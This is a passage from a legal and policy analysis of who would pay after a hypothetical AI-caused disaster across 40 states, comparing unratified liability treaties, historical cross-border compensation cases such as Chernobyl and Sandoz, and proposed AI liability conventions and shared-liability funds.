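The commission would have much more trouble establishing who should pay. Hospital records show when the machines stopped, but proving that this model stopped them may require the developer's logs. Without State A's cooperation, the commission might never see those logs, and State A would dismiss its findings as one-sided. The injured states might freeze State A's assets, but using them for compensation would raise the same immunity problem as the Russian money. The injured states could fund the first payments to families from their own taxes, but this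 would add to the losses of many poorer countries.

The developer could also pay without any state accepting responsibility. In 2010, under pressure from the US government, BP promised $20 billion for claims over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. A claims office funded by BP then paid more than $6 billion to over 200,000 people and businesses in about a year and a half. Those who took a final payment generally gave up their right to sue. But BP was solvent and already liable under American law, whereas an AI developer facing $300 billion in losses might be insolvent, and its liability might be unclear.

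The injured states should open a register of claims within days, even if there is no prospect of money to pay the claims, because a server company may delete its logs after a few weeks. Ukraine's register began taking claims 26 months after the full-scale invasion, but at that point people could still photograph a ruined house.

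## Why many liability treaties never took effect

A liability treaty should settle who owes what before a disaster, rather than leaving it to a claims commission afterwards. Governments have negotiated many such treaties but have often failed to bring them into force. None of the seven treaties below is in force yet, although the one on hazardous cargo will be from November 2027.

| Treaty | Who would pay | Needed to take effect | Obtained by December 2026 |
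|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed oil, 1977 | Operators of offshore wells | 4 ratifications | None; six states signed |
| Dangerous goods by road, rail and inland waterway, 1989 | Carriers | 5 ratifications | 1 (Liberia) |
| Lugano Convention on activities dangerous to the environment, 1993 | Operators of those activities | 3 ratifications | None; nine states signed |
| Hazardous cargo at sea (HNS), 1996, revised 2010 | Shipowners, then companies that receive the cargo | 12 states, four of them with large fleets, and 40 million tonnes of cargo | 13 states, of which the first 12 reported 49.5 million tonnes |
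| Basel protocol on hazardous waste, 1999 | Exporters, then disposal firms | 20 ratifications | About 12 |
| Kyiv protocol on industrial accidents affecting shared waters, 2003 | Operators of industrial plants | 16 ratifications | 1 (Hungary) |
| Antarctic liability annex, 2005 | Organisers of expeditions and cruises | Approval by all 28 states with a vote in 2005 | 19; Japan has decided to become the 20th |

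The Lugano Convention needed only three ratifications and the seabed treaty only four, but neither got any, so high ratification thresholds don't explain why these treaties never took effect. The United States and China have not joined any of the seven treaties listed.

### Hazardous cargo: thirty-one years

The Hazardous and Noxious Substances (HNS) Convention largely copies the oil treaties, including the industry fund that pays above the shipowner's cap. It covers more than 2,000 substances, from acids to liquefied gas. The shipowner and the fund together pay at most 250 million SDR per accident, or about $360 million according to IMO's *HNS treaty to enter into force in 2027*.

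The fund caused most of the delay. Before it could charge its levy, each government had to find out which of its companies received which chemicals, and how much. Governments can get the figures for oil from some refineries and storage depots, but for chemicals they had to track thousands of importers, some of which received a few drums in a container. Few of the governments that ratified the 1996 text ever filed the figures. The 2010 revision exempted packaged goods from the levy and instead raised the cap on shipowners' liability for them. It also made governments report their cargo when they ratify and every year until the treaty takes effect for them, according to IMO's *Ratifications to 2010 HNS Convention*.

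Eight states had joined by early 2026, and Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden ratified together in April. According to IMO's *HNS.2/Circ.17* (2026), these four had received 27.8 million tonnes of the relevant cargo in 2025. The total for all 12 was 49.5 million tonnes, so the first eight had only a little over half of the 40 million they needed. IOPC Funds' *Status of the HNS Convention and 2010 Protocol* gives 29 May 2026 as the date the last condition was met, which started an 18-month wait before the treaty takes effect. Finland became the thirteenth member in June.

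Joining a fund early is a bad deal for a country, because with few other members its importers would pay most of the bill for any accident. The four governments partly solved this by joining together. In 2017 the European Union had asked its members to ratify by May 2021 if possible. They missed that date, but other countries probably would not have supplied the tonnage, since Japan, South Korea and China have still not joined.

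### The Antarctic annex: 28 vetoes

The Antarctic annex is much less demanding. It applies to companies and governments that organise expeditions or cruises. An organiser that causes an environmental emergency and fails to respond must repay any state that responds in its place. If nobody responds, the organiser must generally pay into a fund what a proper response would have cost. Ferrada and Caldera, in *Negotiation, adoption and domestic implementation of the annex on liability*, point out that an organiser owes nothing if it responds, however bad the damage.

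The annex also sets low caps on liability. The operator of a 30,000-ton cruise ship would owe at most 12.2 million SDR, or about $18 million. The negotiators took that figure from a shipping treaty whose caps later rose by half, but the annex's caps stayed the same.

Ferrada and Caldera give three reasons for the delay. Several governments disliked the compromise text, governments run most of the expeditions and would therefore be paying themselves, and Antarctica matters little in domestic politics. The second reason has some unusually good evidence behind it. In 1988 Antarctic Treaty states agreed on much broader strict liability in a treaty on Antarctic mining, where private companies would have paid most of the claims. They then abandoned that treaty in favour of a mining ban, and when they returned to liability, with their own research programmes now among the main defendants, they cut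 it down to the cost of emergency work. (The mining treaty never took effect either, so nobody knows whether governments would have ratified the stricter rule.)

Japan's cabinet decided to accept Annex VI to the Antarctic environmental protocol on 24 November 2026, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *南極の事故費用、活動の主宰者に負担義務 政府が議定書附属書VIの受諾を決定、発効にはなお8か国* (2026). Asked why this had taken twenty years, the environment minister at the time said that Japan had been watching what other states did. Some of those states were presumably waiting to see what Japan did. Japan also had a selfish reason to join, which its foreign ministry states openly in *南極環境保護議定書附属書VI*. It sends a ship to Antarctica every year, and under the annex it could recover the cost of cleaning up after someone else.

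Eight countries still need to give their approval: Argentina, Belgium, Brazil, Bulgaria, China, India, South Korea and the United States. American companies ran 312 of the 583 tourist voyages in the 2024–25 season, according to 日本時事新聞, so the United States would probably have to discipline more companies than any other country. At the 2025 meeting of the treaty states, the American delegation suggested that another decision on the timetable might not be a good use of time. Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomacy in plain English* (2025) reports that most of the others agreed to set a date for new liability talks by 2030.

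### The explanations, tested on treaties that worked

Around 2000, legal scholars began to ask why these treaties had failed. The main contributions came from Robin Churchill in 2001, Anne Daniel in 2003, Jutta Brunnée in 2004, Alan Boyle in 2005 and Noah Sachs in 2008. Explanations in the literature include the cost to industry, a lack of insurance, conflicts with national law, vague definitions of damage, exporting countries having nothing to gain, and other rules that made a treaty unnecessary. Each is plausible for at least one of the failures, but several apply equally well to the nuclear and oil treaties, which did take effect.

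Cost alone is a poor explanation for why these treaties never took effect. Shipowners, oil importers and nuclear operators pay under treaties that did, but they got a cap on their liability in exchange. The Lugano Convention imposed strict liability on dangerous businesses with no cap, which gave them a strong reason to lobby against it. The seabed treaty had a cap, but it let a member impose unlimited liability for its own wells, which removed most of the cap's appeal.

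The availability of insurance is a better explanation, because a duty to insure works only if someone sells the insurance. Shipowners could already get it from mutual clubs, which they had owned since the nineteenth century. IMO expects about 65,000 ships to need insurance certificates under the HNS Convention, and the clubs can insure most of them. Waste exporters had nothing comparable, and Ferrada and Caldera note that it is still unclear how insurance for the Antarctic annex would work. Insurers were also nervous about nuclear reactors, so governments kept the liability caps low and promised public money on top. They were not prepared to do this for waste traders.

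A liability treaty can force a country to rewrite its rules on fault, proof and time limits. Sachs argues that negotiators tried to harmonise too much at once. Conflict with national law seems to matter more the later a treaty arrives. The nuclear treaties changed national law at least as drastically as those that never took effect, by barring lawsuits against suppliers. But in 1960 very few countries had any law on nuclear accidents, so there was little to displace. By the time the US Congress acted on oil spills in 1990, several states had their own laws, which their senators would not give up.

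Vague definitions are not a very good explanation for why these treaties never took effect. The 1969 oil convention defined pollution damage so loosely that, after a 1979 tanker spill in the Baltic, the Soviet Union calculated environmental damage with a formula based on the volume of polluted water. The oil fund's members decided in 1980 not to pay claims based on theoretical models, and they tightened the definition in the 1992 treaties. So governments can fix a vague text once it is in force. The Antarctic annex hardly uses the concept of damage, yet it still has not taken effect.

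Other rules made some of the treaties less useful. North Sea oil companies had already signed a contract among themselves in 1974, promising to pay for spills without proof of fault, and it still operates. The EU's 2004 directive on environmental damage does part of what the Lugano and Kyiv treaties were meant to do. But the voluntary schemes that tanker owners and oil companies set up in 1969 and 1971 did not stop governments from ratifying the oil treaties. Those schemes ended in 1997 because the treaties had largely replaced them.

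The explanation that holds up best is that countries that export the risk have little reason to join. Many of the countries that joined the Basel protocol are developing countries worried about receiving waste, such as Ghana and Ethiopia, and none is among the main producers of it. The Kyiv protocol supports the explanation even more clearly. Governments wrote it after a dam at a Romanian gold mine broke in January 2000 and released cyanide that flowed through Hungary and on down the Danube. Twenty-four governments signed the protocol, but only Hungary, which lies downstream of several of its neighbours, ratified it. River pollution flows downstream, so an upstream state that joins takes on liability and gets little in return.

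Oil is different because a country that imports it by tanker can also suffer a spill on its own coast. Its companies pay into the compensation fund, and its fishers may collect from it. Countries with reactors can also endanger each other, at least among the Western European neighbours that wrote the first nuclear liability treaty.

Brunnée and Boyle question whether detailed liability treaties are worth the effort. Brunnée thinks that regulating an activity generally protects the environment better than lawsuits after the damage. Boyle saw promise in general principles of the kind the International Law Commission was then drafting. If they are right, some governments stayed out because they correctly judged that a treaty would add little. This is believable for Western Europe, where victims could already sue across borders under common rules, but less so for Ivory Coast, where contractors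 dumped toxic waste from the ship Probo Koala around Abidjan in 2006 and tens of thousands of people sought medical help.

### What the nuclear and oil treaties had

Industry wanted the nuclear treaties. American reactor makers would not risk unlimited lawsuits in Europe, so the treaties channelled liability to the operators of nuclear plants. Industry applied the same pressure thirty years later. The 1963 Vienna Convention had few members before Chernobyl, but after the Soviet Union collapsed, Western engineering firms were reluctant to repair Soviet-designed reactors without protection from lawsuits. Ukraine joined the convention in 1996 and Russia in 2005.

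Both systems also had few payers. A government knows where its reactors are, and the oil fund bills only large importers. The HNS treaty is otherwise very similar to the oil treaty, so its long delay shows how much having few payers matters.

Disasters explain less about which liability treaties took effect than is often assumed. They seem to help get a text written, but ratification takes place years later, after media attention has faded, and depends on who gains. The Torrey Canyon spill hurried the negotiators, who finished the first oil convention 32 months later, and the Romanian cyanide spill also produced a treaty quickly. But the Probo Koala did not persuade any major waste exporter to ratify the Basel protocol, and the first nuclear treaties came decades before Chernobyl.

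The threat of harsher law has been more effective at bringing treaties into force. After the Erika spill of 1999, the European Commission proposed a separate European fund of €1 billion. Shipping nations and the oil industry preferred one international system to several regional ones, so governments agreed on the Supplementary Fund in May 2003. It took effect in March 2005, less than two years later, which is much faster than most liability treaties.

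### How frontier AI scores

| Factor | For an AI treaty | Against | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An industry that wants a cap | One catastrophe could bankrupt any developer | Developers build without a cap already | Weak |
| Few payers | A small number of companies train frontier models | Anyone can alter a published model | Strong |
| Risk in both directions | American models could harm China, and the reverse | Most other countries would only be victims | Fairly strong |
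| Insurance | Insurers already sell cover for cyberattacks | They have no loss history, and one model could hit thousands of clients at once | Weak |
| A recent disaster | The Hugging Face intrusion showed how one could start | It killed nobody and caused limited losses | Absent |
| Threat of harsher law | California bars the defence that an AI acted on its own, and the EU has extended strict product liability to software | The US government has tried to stop states from regulating AI | Mixed |

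In these respects, frontier AI looks more like the tanker business before the Torrey Canyon spill than like the waste trade. The payers are few and rich, and the United States and China, which have most of the developers, could each be injured by the other's models. But the two countries might decide that threats or stronger defences would protect them better than a compensation treaty. Both have also stayed out of treaties where the risk ran in both directions, and the United States has stayed out of the ones on oil spills.

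The industry's lack of interest in a cap may be the easiest of these factors to change. Developers do not ask for a cap because no court has yet held one of them liable for a catastrophe. If California or the European Union adopted unlimited strict liability for frontier models, a treaty that offered a cap and a single set of rules would become attractive, much as the Supplementary Fund did after the Commission's proposal. But federal policy could also turn developers against a treaty. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and a federal law that shielded developers from lawsuits would give them most of what a treaty could offer without requiring anything in return.

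Conventions are also easier to adopt when there is little existing law to displace, as with nuclear power in 1960. There is still little law specific to AI accidents, but legislatures are now writing it. In ten years an AI convention might have to override dozens of national statutes, each with defenders.

The rule on entry into force could by itself decide whether an AI convention succeeds. If the convention required ratification by every state with a frontier developer, State A in the test case could block it by not ratifying, just as any of the eight states that have yet to approve the Antarctic annex can block that. If it required ratification by any 20 states, the 40 injured states could bring it into force on their own, but it would not bind State A unless State A joined. The HNS formula is a reasonable compromise because it requires members with substantial financial backing but does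 not specify which states they must be. An AI convention might replace the 40-million-tonne threshold with a minimum share of developers' worldwide sales, which the European Union and a few other large markets could perhaps reach together.

Even the successful treaties were slow to take effect. The first oil convention took effect in June 1975, more than eight years after the Torrey Canyon ran aground. If the test case happened in 2027 and governments worked at the same pace, their treaty would start in 2035. The 2,000 bereaved families would get nothing from it unless governments agreed to make it retroactive.

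## Why injured states rarely claim

Where no liability treaty applies, an injured government can still accuse the other state of breaking the no-harm rule and ask for compensation. Governments seldom do this, even when the source of the harm is well known. Two disasters in 1986 sent pollution across European borders, and neither led to a claim by one state against another.

### Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours. They found out two days later, when a worker at a Swedish nuclear plant set off a radiation alarm (Malone, *The Chernobyl Accident*). By early May the wind had spread fallout over much of Europe.

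The immediate losses abroad were mostly agricultural. Governments banned or discouraged the sale of some foods, and many people stopped buying fresh milk and vegetables anyway. Italian farmers said they were losing $3.3 million a day, and the West German government thought the country's losses might reach billions.

German law already required the federal government to compensate people in Germany for nuclear damage, up to a total of DM 1 billion, if they could not get compensation from the country where the accident happened. According to an official's account published by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), the first claim forms came back on 28 May. By 10 September the office handling claims had processed about 300,000 applications and ordered payments of DM 280 million, or about DM 930 per application. The total eventually reached almost DM 500 million, about half of which the government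 did not legally owe but paid to save businesses from hardship. Fifteen years later the office was still paying hunters DM 400 for each adult wild boar that was too radioactive to eat.

In Britain, Welsh farmers had received more than £8.9 million in compensation by 1998 (Brady 1998, *Chernobyl compensation for Welsh farmers nears £9m*). Taxpayers bore the cost in both countries.

A minister told parliament that on 10 July 1986 Britain formally reserved its right to claim from the Soviet Union over Chernobyl (Hansard 1986). A reservation makes it harder to argue later that a government gave up its claim by staying silent. Malone cites press reports that West Germany demanded payment for its farmers and that Swedish officials studied a claim but thought they probably could not bring one. None of the three governments took the matter further, though one Italian farmer sued the Soviet Union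 for $730.

The Soviet Union replied that the accident had released nothing harmful to other states, according to a legal study published by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019). On that view, foreign governments had caused the losses by restricting safe food.

It would have been hard to make the Soviet Union pay for the damage from Chernobyl, because it was outside the nuclear liability treaties and had not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. It had joined a 1979 convention on air pollution, but lawyers doubted that this covered radioactivity, and according to a footnote in the convention, it contains no rule on state liability. Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* thought the chances of compensation were slim. One of them, Edith Brown Weiss of Georgetown University, argued that the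 Soviet Union had at least owed its neighbours a timely warning, as Albania had in the *Corfu Channel* case. That was probably the best legal argument, but it would have covered only part of the losses, because even farmers who might have kept their cows indoors after an earlier warning could not have kept fallout off their vegetables.

Governments were much quicker to agree on how to handle future accidents. Within months of Chernobyl, 62 states had negotiated two conventions in about four weeks, one on early notification and one on emergency assistance. Neither provides compensation for victims. The duty to notify is also weak, because the state where the accident happens judges whether the release could matter to another country. Under that rule, the Soviet Union could have said nothing about Chernobyl and still claimed to be complying.

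### The Sandoz fire

On 1 November 1986, a warehouse owned by the Swiss chemical company Sandoz burned down near Basel. It held about 1,200 tonnes of pesticides, solvents and other toxic chemicals, and water from the firefighting washed some of them into the Rhine. The International Commission for the Protection of the Rhine says fish died along more than 400 kilometres of the river and waterworks had to stop taking drinking water from it.

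After the warehouse fire that polluted the Rhine, Switzerland's neighbours had a better legal case than the states affected by Chernobyl. Nobody disputed the source of the pollution, and Switzerland and its neighbours were parties to a 1976 treaty against chemical pollution of the river. The neighbours could also have argued that Switzerland had supervised the warehouse badly, since Swiss chemical companies had largely inspected themselves. Eawag's *Rhine running red, fish dead* (2016) reports that the authorities set up chemical inspectorates and adopted rules on major accidents only after the fire.

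No government brought a claim, and Switzerland left compensation to Sandoz. The company paid 43 million Swiss francs to Switzerland and the other affected Rhine countries, Swissinfo reports. Its managers were never held to account, although two firefighters faced charges over the pollution.

In 1987 the Rhine states adopted the Rhine Action Programme, a joint clean-up plan to bring salmon back to the river by 2000. Salmon returned to some tributaries in the 1990s. Eawag, a Swiss water research institute, concludes that the accident was good for water protection overall. A court could have ordered Switzerland to pay for the dead eels, but it would have had much more trouble making five countries clean up the river together.

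### Haze over Southeast Asia

Cooperation has worked less well against the smoke that drifts from Indonesia over Singapore and Malaysia in many dry seasons. People in Indonesia clear forest and peatland by burning, often on or near oil palm and pulpwood plantations. By October 1997, doctors in the three countries had treated more than 200,000 people for illnesses related to the smoke.

Indonesia and its neighbours signed a regional haze agreement in 2002, but Indonesia did not ratify it until 2014, and one of the worst hazes came the following year. At a seminar described by ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore, a legal scholar said that the affected countries could hold Indonesia responsible under international law but none had. She attributed this to the "ASEAN way", Southeast Asian governments' habit of not interfering in each other's affairs. Another likely reason is that many of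 the plantation companies come from Singapore and Malaysia, so Indonesia could reply that the claimants' own firms had profited from the fires.

In 2014 Singapore passed a law that let it act against haze without accusing Indonesia. Companies that cause haze, including companies abroad, can be fined up to S$100,000 for each day of haze in Singapore (Nurhidayah, 2015, *International law and ASEAN approach on transboundary haze pollution*).

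### What held governments back

In 1996, a British minister said Britain had not pursued the Chernobyl claim because no treaty supported it and it was "unrealistic" to expect the Soviet Union to pay (Hansard (1996)). The second reason was hard to dispute, since Chernobyl probably cost hundreds of billions of dollars over two decades, much of it within the Soviet Union, which collapsed in 1991. Foreign governments and a development bank they own later paid most of the roughly €2 billion it cost to enclose the ruined reactor, and some of that money came from the injured countries.

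Uncertain law alone is a less convincing explanation, because the Rhine states had better legal arguments and did not claim either. Proving causation was also less of an obstacle than it might seem. Malone points out that linking one person's cancer to one source of pollution years later can be almost impossible, but the German government could have presented a large claim without mentioning cancer. It had 300,000 files showing what farmers and others had lost within weeks of the accident.

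Fear of setting a precedent probably mattered more. Malone reports that Britain's agriculture minister hesitated to claim because Scandinavian countries might then claim for acid rain from Britain. West Germany was in a similar position on the Rhine, where a BASF plant spilled a herbicide a few weeks after the Sandoz fire. Nuclear states also resisted a general rule making governments pay. The International Law Commission (2004) notes that France, Britain and the United States opposed adding state liability to the Vienna Convention when governments were revising it.

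Fear of a precedent doesn't fully explain Sweden's decision, because a rule that polluting states must pay could have helped Sweden as well as hurt it. Sweden was a victim of acid rain and could have gained from such a rule. It also had a nuclear plant about 20 kilometres from Copenhagen, so it might one day have been the defendant.

The sums at stake were also small for a rich country. Germany's payments came to roughly $230 million at the time. A lawsuit could have damaged relations with Moscow while the two sides were negotiating over nuclear weapons. In the Sandoz case, the governments had even less reason to sue Switzerland, because they could get money from a solvent company through a settlement.

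### Governments that did pay

Governments have sometimes paid for cross-border harm while refusing to say they had to. On 1 March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, in the Pacific, was much more powerful than expected. Fallout covered the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese tuna boat with a crew of 23, one of whom died that September. Fish prices in Japan fell sharply.

The United States first suggested $150,000. Japan put its losses at just over $7 million, of which only about $800,000 was direct damage, according to a memorandum published by the US State Department. The American ambassador considered the problem mainly political. In another department record, an American official worried about "unfortunate" precedents, while Japan's foreign minister warned that too small a sum would damage relations.

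The two governments also argued about the wording. According to a telegram in the files of the US State Department (1954), a Japanese official told the American embassy in December that his ministry thought the United States was legally liable but did not want to press the point. He asked whether the Americans could delete the phrase describing their payment as an act of grace. The embassy thought this unlikely because the phrase was essential to the United States.

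On 4 January 1955, in a note reproduced by the human rights group ICAAD, the United States offered Japan $2 million *ex gratia*, "without reference to the question of legal liability". Japan set aside three-quarters of the money for the tuna industry, and the Lucky Dragon's fishermen received about $5,500 each. The Marshall Islanders exposed to the same fallout lived under American administration and had no government of their own to claim for them.

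Colombia settled a dispute with Ecuador over aerial spraying only after Ecuador took it to court. Colombian planes had sprayed weedkiller on coca crops near the border, and Ecuador said it drifted across, destroying crops, killing livestock and making farmers ill. Ecuador sued in the International Court of Justice in 2008, relying partly on a treaty between states in the Americas that sends disputes there. The two countries settled in September 2013, shortly before the hearings. Colombia agreed to pay $15 million for development projects on Ecuador's side of the border, according to EcoAméricas' *Colombia, Ecuador reach aerial-spray accord*.

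The settlement also changed how Colombia sprayed. Columbia Law School's *Aerial Herbicide Spraying Case Removed from the ICJ's List* (2013) lists an exclusion zone along the border, a joint commission to check whether spray from outside the zone was still drifting into Ecuador, and a way to settle later disputes. The Court closed the case without deciding whether Colombia had broken the law. Ecuador called the result a complete victory, but IPS's *Ecuador-Colombia Settlement Won't End Spraying* (2013) reports that people who had been sprayed were angry at the secrecy of the deal, and that nobody had explained how or when the money would be invested.

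The United States also settled with Iran in 1996 over an Iranian airliner that an American warship had shot down in 1988. It agreed to pay $61.8 million for 248 Iranian victims, or about $249,000 each, without admitting liability.

| Harm | Immediate source | Main states with a claim | Payment by the state of origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bikini test, 1954 | The US government | Japan | $2 million |
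| Cosmos 954, 1978 | The Soviet government | Canada | C$3 million |
| Iranian airliner, 1988 | The US Navy | Iran | $61.8 million for deaths |
| Herbicide spraying, settled 2013 | Colombian government operations | Ecuador | $15 million |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | A Soviet state power plant | Many European states | None |
| Sandoz fire, 1986 | A private company | The other Rhine states | None; the company paid |
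| Haze, since the 1990s | Mostly companies and farmers | Singapore, Malaysia and others | None |

In all four cases where a government paid, its own operations had caused the harm. That cannot be the whole explanation, because it was also true of Chernobyl, and the Soviet Union did not pay. The clearest difference is that each of the four governments was dealing mainly with one injured state and could end the dispute with one limited payment. If the Soviet Union had paid West Germany, many other countries would have asked for the same. The governments that paid also had something to gain. For example, the United States wanted to keep Japan's goodwill, and Colombia avoided a possible judgment against it.

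### Who would claim in the test case

State A would probably be much better able to pay than the Soviet Union was, since a country with a frontier AI developer is likely to be rich. The average loss of $7.5 billion for each injured state is about ten times what West Germany paid its farmers and others, even after adjusting for inflation. For a small country, that could be more than the government collects in taxes in a year. Good relations with State A would matter less to it than good relations with the Soviet Union did to West Germany or Britain in 1986.

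The deaths would also make a claim more likely. Chernobyl left foreign governments with contaminated milk and a statistical risk of cancer, but each injured state in the test case would have about 50 identifiable dead patients. The Netherlands and Australia have pursued Russia for years over the passengers killed on Flight MH17 in 2014, despite little prospect of payment.

States with their own frontier developers would be the most hesitant. Any rule they established against State A could apply to them after the next accident, as Britain feared with acid rain. They could limit this risk by basing the claim on narrow facts, such as a written warning that State A's officials had ignored, instead of arguing that a state must pay whenever a model does harm. They could also ask for an *ex gratia* payment, which sets a weaker precedent for both sides. Most of the 40 states would have no frontier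 developer, so they would have less reason to worry.

Injured states are more likely to be held back by their dependence on State A. A government whose hospitals, banks and tax offices run on AI services from State A may fear losing access or paying more, even if State A never threatens this. Dependent states can still receive payment, however. Japan relied on the United States for its defence in 1954, and the United States paid partly to keep it friendly. State A's companies would also want to keep their customers in 40 countries. A government afraid to accuse State A could follow Singapore and fine the developer instead, or make it pay compensation before selling there again.

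The developer might offer a settlement, as Sandoz did. That could satisfy the families, but few companies could pay $300 billion, so governments would still have to decide whether to pursue State A for the rest. They might prefer to trade their claims for something State A could give more easily, such as access to the developer's logs, a right to inspect its future models and a promise to warn them of future accidents. After Chernobyl, governments agreed within months to warn each other of nuclear accidents, but they never reached a deal on compensation for Chernobyl itself.

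Damage on this scale would therefore make governments more willing to claim, but it would also make State A less willing to pay, because any payment to one state would set a precedent for the other 39. No national government is known to have brought an international claim against China over Covid-19, which killed millions of people. Missouri sued, but it is a US state and acted alone. The 40 states would do better to claim together, because State A could then settle once and would find it harder to punish any one of them.

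The most likely result is that most of the injured states would reserve their rights within weeks, some would present a joint claim, and State A would eventually offer a lump sum without admitting liability. If it paid for deaths at the rate the United States paid Iran, 2,000 deaths would cost it about $500 million, which a rich state could easily afford. State A would be much less likely to pay for the lost business, which makes up most of the $300 billion.

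## Proposals for an AI liability convention and what stands in their way

A convention agreed before a catastrophe could spare the injured states from bargaining with State A over a lump sum. No government is known to have drafted one. Most published plans for an AI treaty are about preventing disasters, and the most detailed plans for compensation are national.

### Safety treaties that leave compensation for later

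Villalobos and Maas (2024) observed in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that very few proposals for governing AI discussed how to design a treaty. They examined framework conventions, in which governments agree on general terms and settle the details later. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) propose one in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. The convention's safety protocol would sort AI systems into four levels of risk. Systems at the lowest level would need no common rules, and those at the next would need a licence. Only a joint international laboratory could build systems at the third level, and nobody could build the most dangerous ones until adequate safeguards existed.

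This plan devotes only a few lines to liability. A new international agency would draft liability rules for developers, users and the companies that supply computing power. An adjudicator could hear cases from countries without adequate liability laws, which might help the widow if State D lacked them. But the adjudicator would only recommend remedies to a political council, on which State A might well have a seat. The plan has no compensation fund.

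*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the treaty proposals made since 2023 and adds its own. Under its proposal, developers training models with more than a set amount of computing power would undergo audits, and a network of government safety institutes could pause a project if the risks were unacceptable. The five processes it covers in support of such a treaty include auditing and verification but not compensation.

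*Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (Llerena, 2023) comes closer to proposing liability. Its treaty would require states to create civil or criminal penalties for private developers that undermine it, and a state that failed to do so could itself be held responsible. Companies would also have to report damage from their models to a national authority, a requirement borrowed from the biosafety protocol. These measures would help victims find out what happened, but penalties paid to a government would not compensate them.

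The Council of Europe adopted the first binding AI treaty in May 2024 to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Law Society of Ireland's *First binding international treaty on use of AI* (2024)). Parties to the treaty must provide remedies when AI leads to human rights violations. However, Cass-Beggs and colleagues note that each country can decide how to apply the treaty to private companies, and the treaty creates no fund.

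### Plans for paying victims

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, asks which existing compensation systems might suit AI harm that crosses borders. Tran sorts harms by how complicated they are and how quickly they require a response. A nuclear accident is relatively simple because its source is known, but its effects can last for decades. A financial crash is complicated and needs a response within days. AI could cause both kinds of harm and others, so Tran concludes that no single compensation system would be enough.

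One model for compensating deaths and injuries is the no-fault scheme that the World Health Organization and its partners set up for Covid-19 vaccines. Claimants did not have to prove carelessness, and the scheme covered countries with weak courts or armed conflicts. Tran also considers the International Monetary Fund, which could help an injured government through a payment crisis. But the IMF lends money, so the injured country's taxpayers would eventually pay.

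Tran objects mainly that such schemes could make the public pay for risks that private companies take for profit. Vaccination in a pandemic benefits everyone, but it is less obvious that a new AI model does. Tran adds that slow government action after an AI incident may do less harm than it would in a pandemic or a financial crash. That seems doubtful for the test case, in which hospitals and payment systems fail in 40 states. Tran expects a workable system to combine strict liability with shared funds, but proposes no design because the political obstacles are so large.

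*The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2021), a paper from New Zealand, proposes using a fund where liability law cannot establish who is responsible. New Zealand has had a similar public scheme since 1974. It compensates most accidental injuries, and victims generally cannot sue.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, begins with the problem that a company cannot pay more than it owns. Once a possible disaster would bankrupt a developer, making it even worse costs the developer nothing extra. Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one could not, much as insurers in American states cover the policies of a failed competitor. Each would contribute according to its riskiness, for example:

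**company's share = unpaid damages × its risk score ÷ total score of all contributing companies**

Suppose the developer in the test case can pay $100 billion of the $300 billion, and four other companies have risk scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. They would owe $80 billion, $60 billion, $40 billion and $20 billion. If the riskiest of the four had halved its score beforehand, it would owe $50 billion instead of $80 billion. Friedman hopes the prospect of such bills would lead developers to monitor each other and share safety tools.

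The score is a weak point because Friedman suggests basing it on computing power, model size and AI revenue, which measure a developer's size but not its caution. An $80 billion bill could also bankrupt a second company. Friedman responds more convincingly to the worry that developers would take extra risks if competitors shared the cost. Competitors could pay only after the responsible company ran out of money, or treat their payments as loans to it.

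Friedman had American law in mind. For the idea to work across borders, governments would need a common liability rule, and each would have to collect from its own developers. Chinese companies would then pay for American accidents, and American companies for Chinese ones.

One possible liability rule is in the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, without a cap. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model had acted unexpectedly, or use contracts to make customers cover their liability. But the bill does not require them to hold insurance, and it creates no fund.

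The bill could also help foreigners, because it applies if the model was commercially available in the state that passes it, even if the harm happened elsewhere. If California passed it and the developer sold the model there, the widow could apparently sue over her husband's death in State D. The developer would no doubt argue that one American state's law cannot apply to a death in another country.

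### What a drafter would have to decide

A convention could cover every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Developers and insurers would then know in advance which models counted. But the model bill suggests a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, while one of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed suggests 10²¹, 100,000 times lower. Any figure will also become outdated as training gets more efficient. The alternative is to cover every model capable of catastrophic harm, including a small one that someone has retrained for hacking, but nobody may know what a model can do until it has done it. A sensible compromise would base the duty to buy insurance on computing power and liability on the harm itself.

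The next choice is how serious the harm must be. The bill requires at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Fixed numbers would exclude everyday fraud and hacking. A general phrase such as "serious transboundary harm" would better cover disasters nobody had imagined, but State A could argue about it for years. If a convention uses numbers, it should add up the harm in all countries, because each injured state in the test case has only about 50 deaths and would not reach 100 alone.

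The drafter must also decide which losses to cover. If the convention covers only death, injury and property damage, the available money can meet a larger share of claims, and insurers can estimate the cost more easily. But most of the $300 billion is probably lost business. The oil funds pay businesses closely linked to the damage but not those affected more remotely, which seems a reasonable compromise.

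There is a case for making the developer pay first because it can insure its models, the customer because it chose the task, or the developer's home state because it is the least likely to go bankrupt. Victims would probably do best under the nuclear treaties' order, in which the operator pays first and the state covers any gap in insurance. The bill also puts liability on the developer, but it lets victims sue customers and server companies under other laws, which is fairer than the nuclear treaties' strict channelling of liability to the operator.

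The case for a liability cap is that insurers can price coverage with a known maximum payout, and that the United States and China would be more likely to join the convention. The case against it, which follows from Friedman's argument, is that a developer already has little reason to worry about losses larger than its own wealth, and a cap would lower that threshold.

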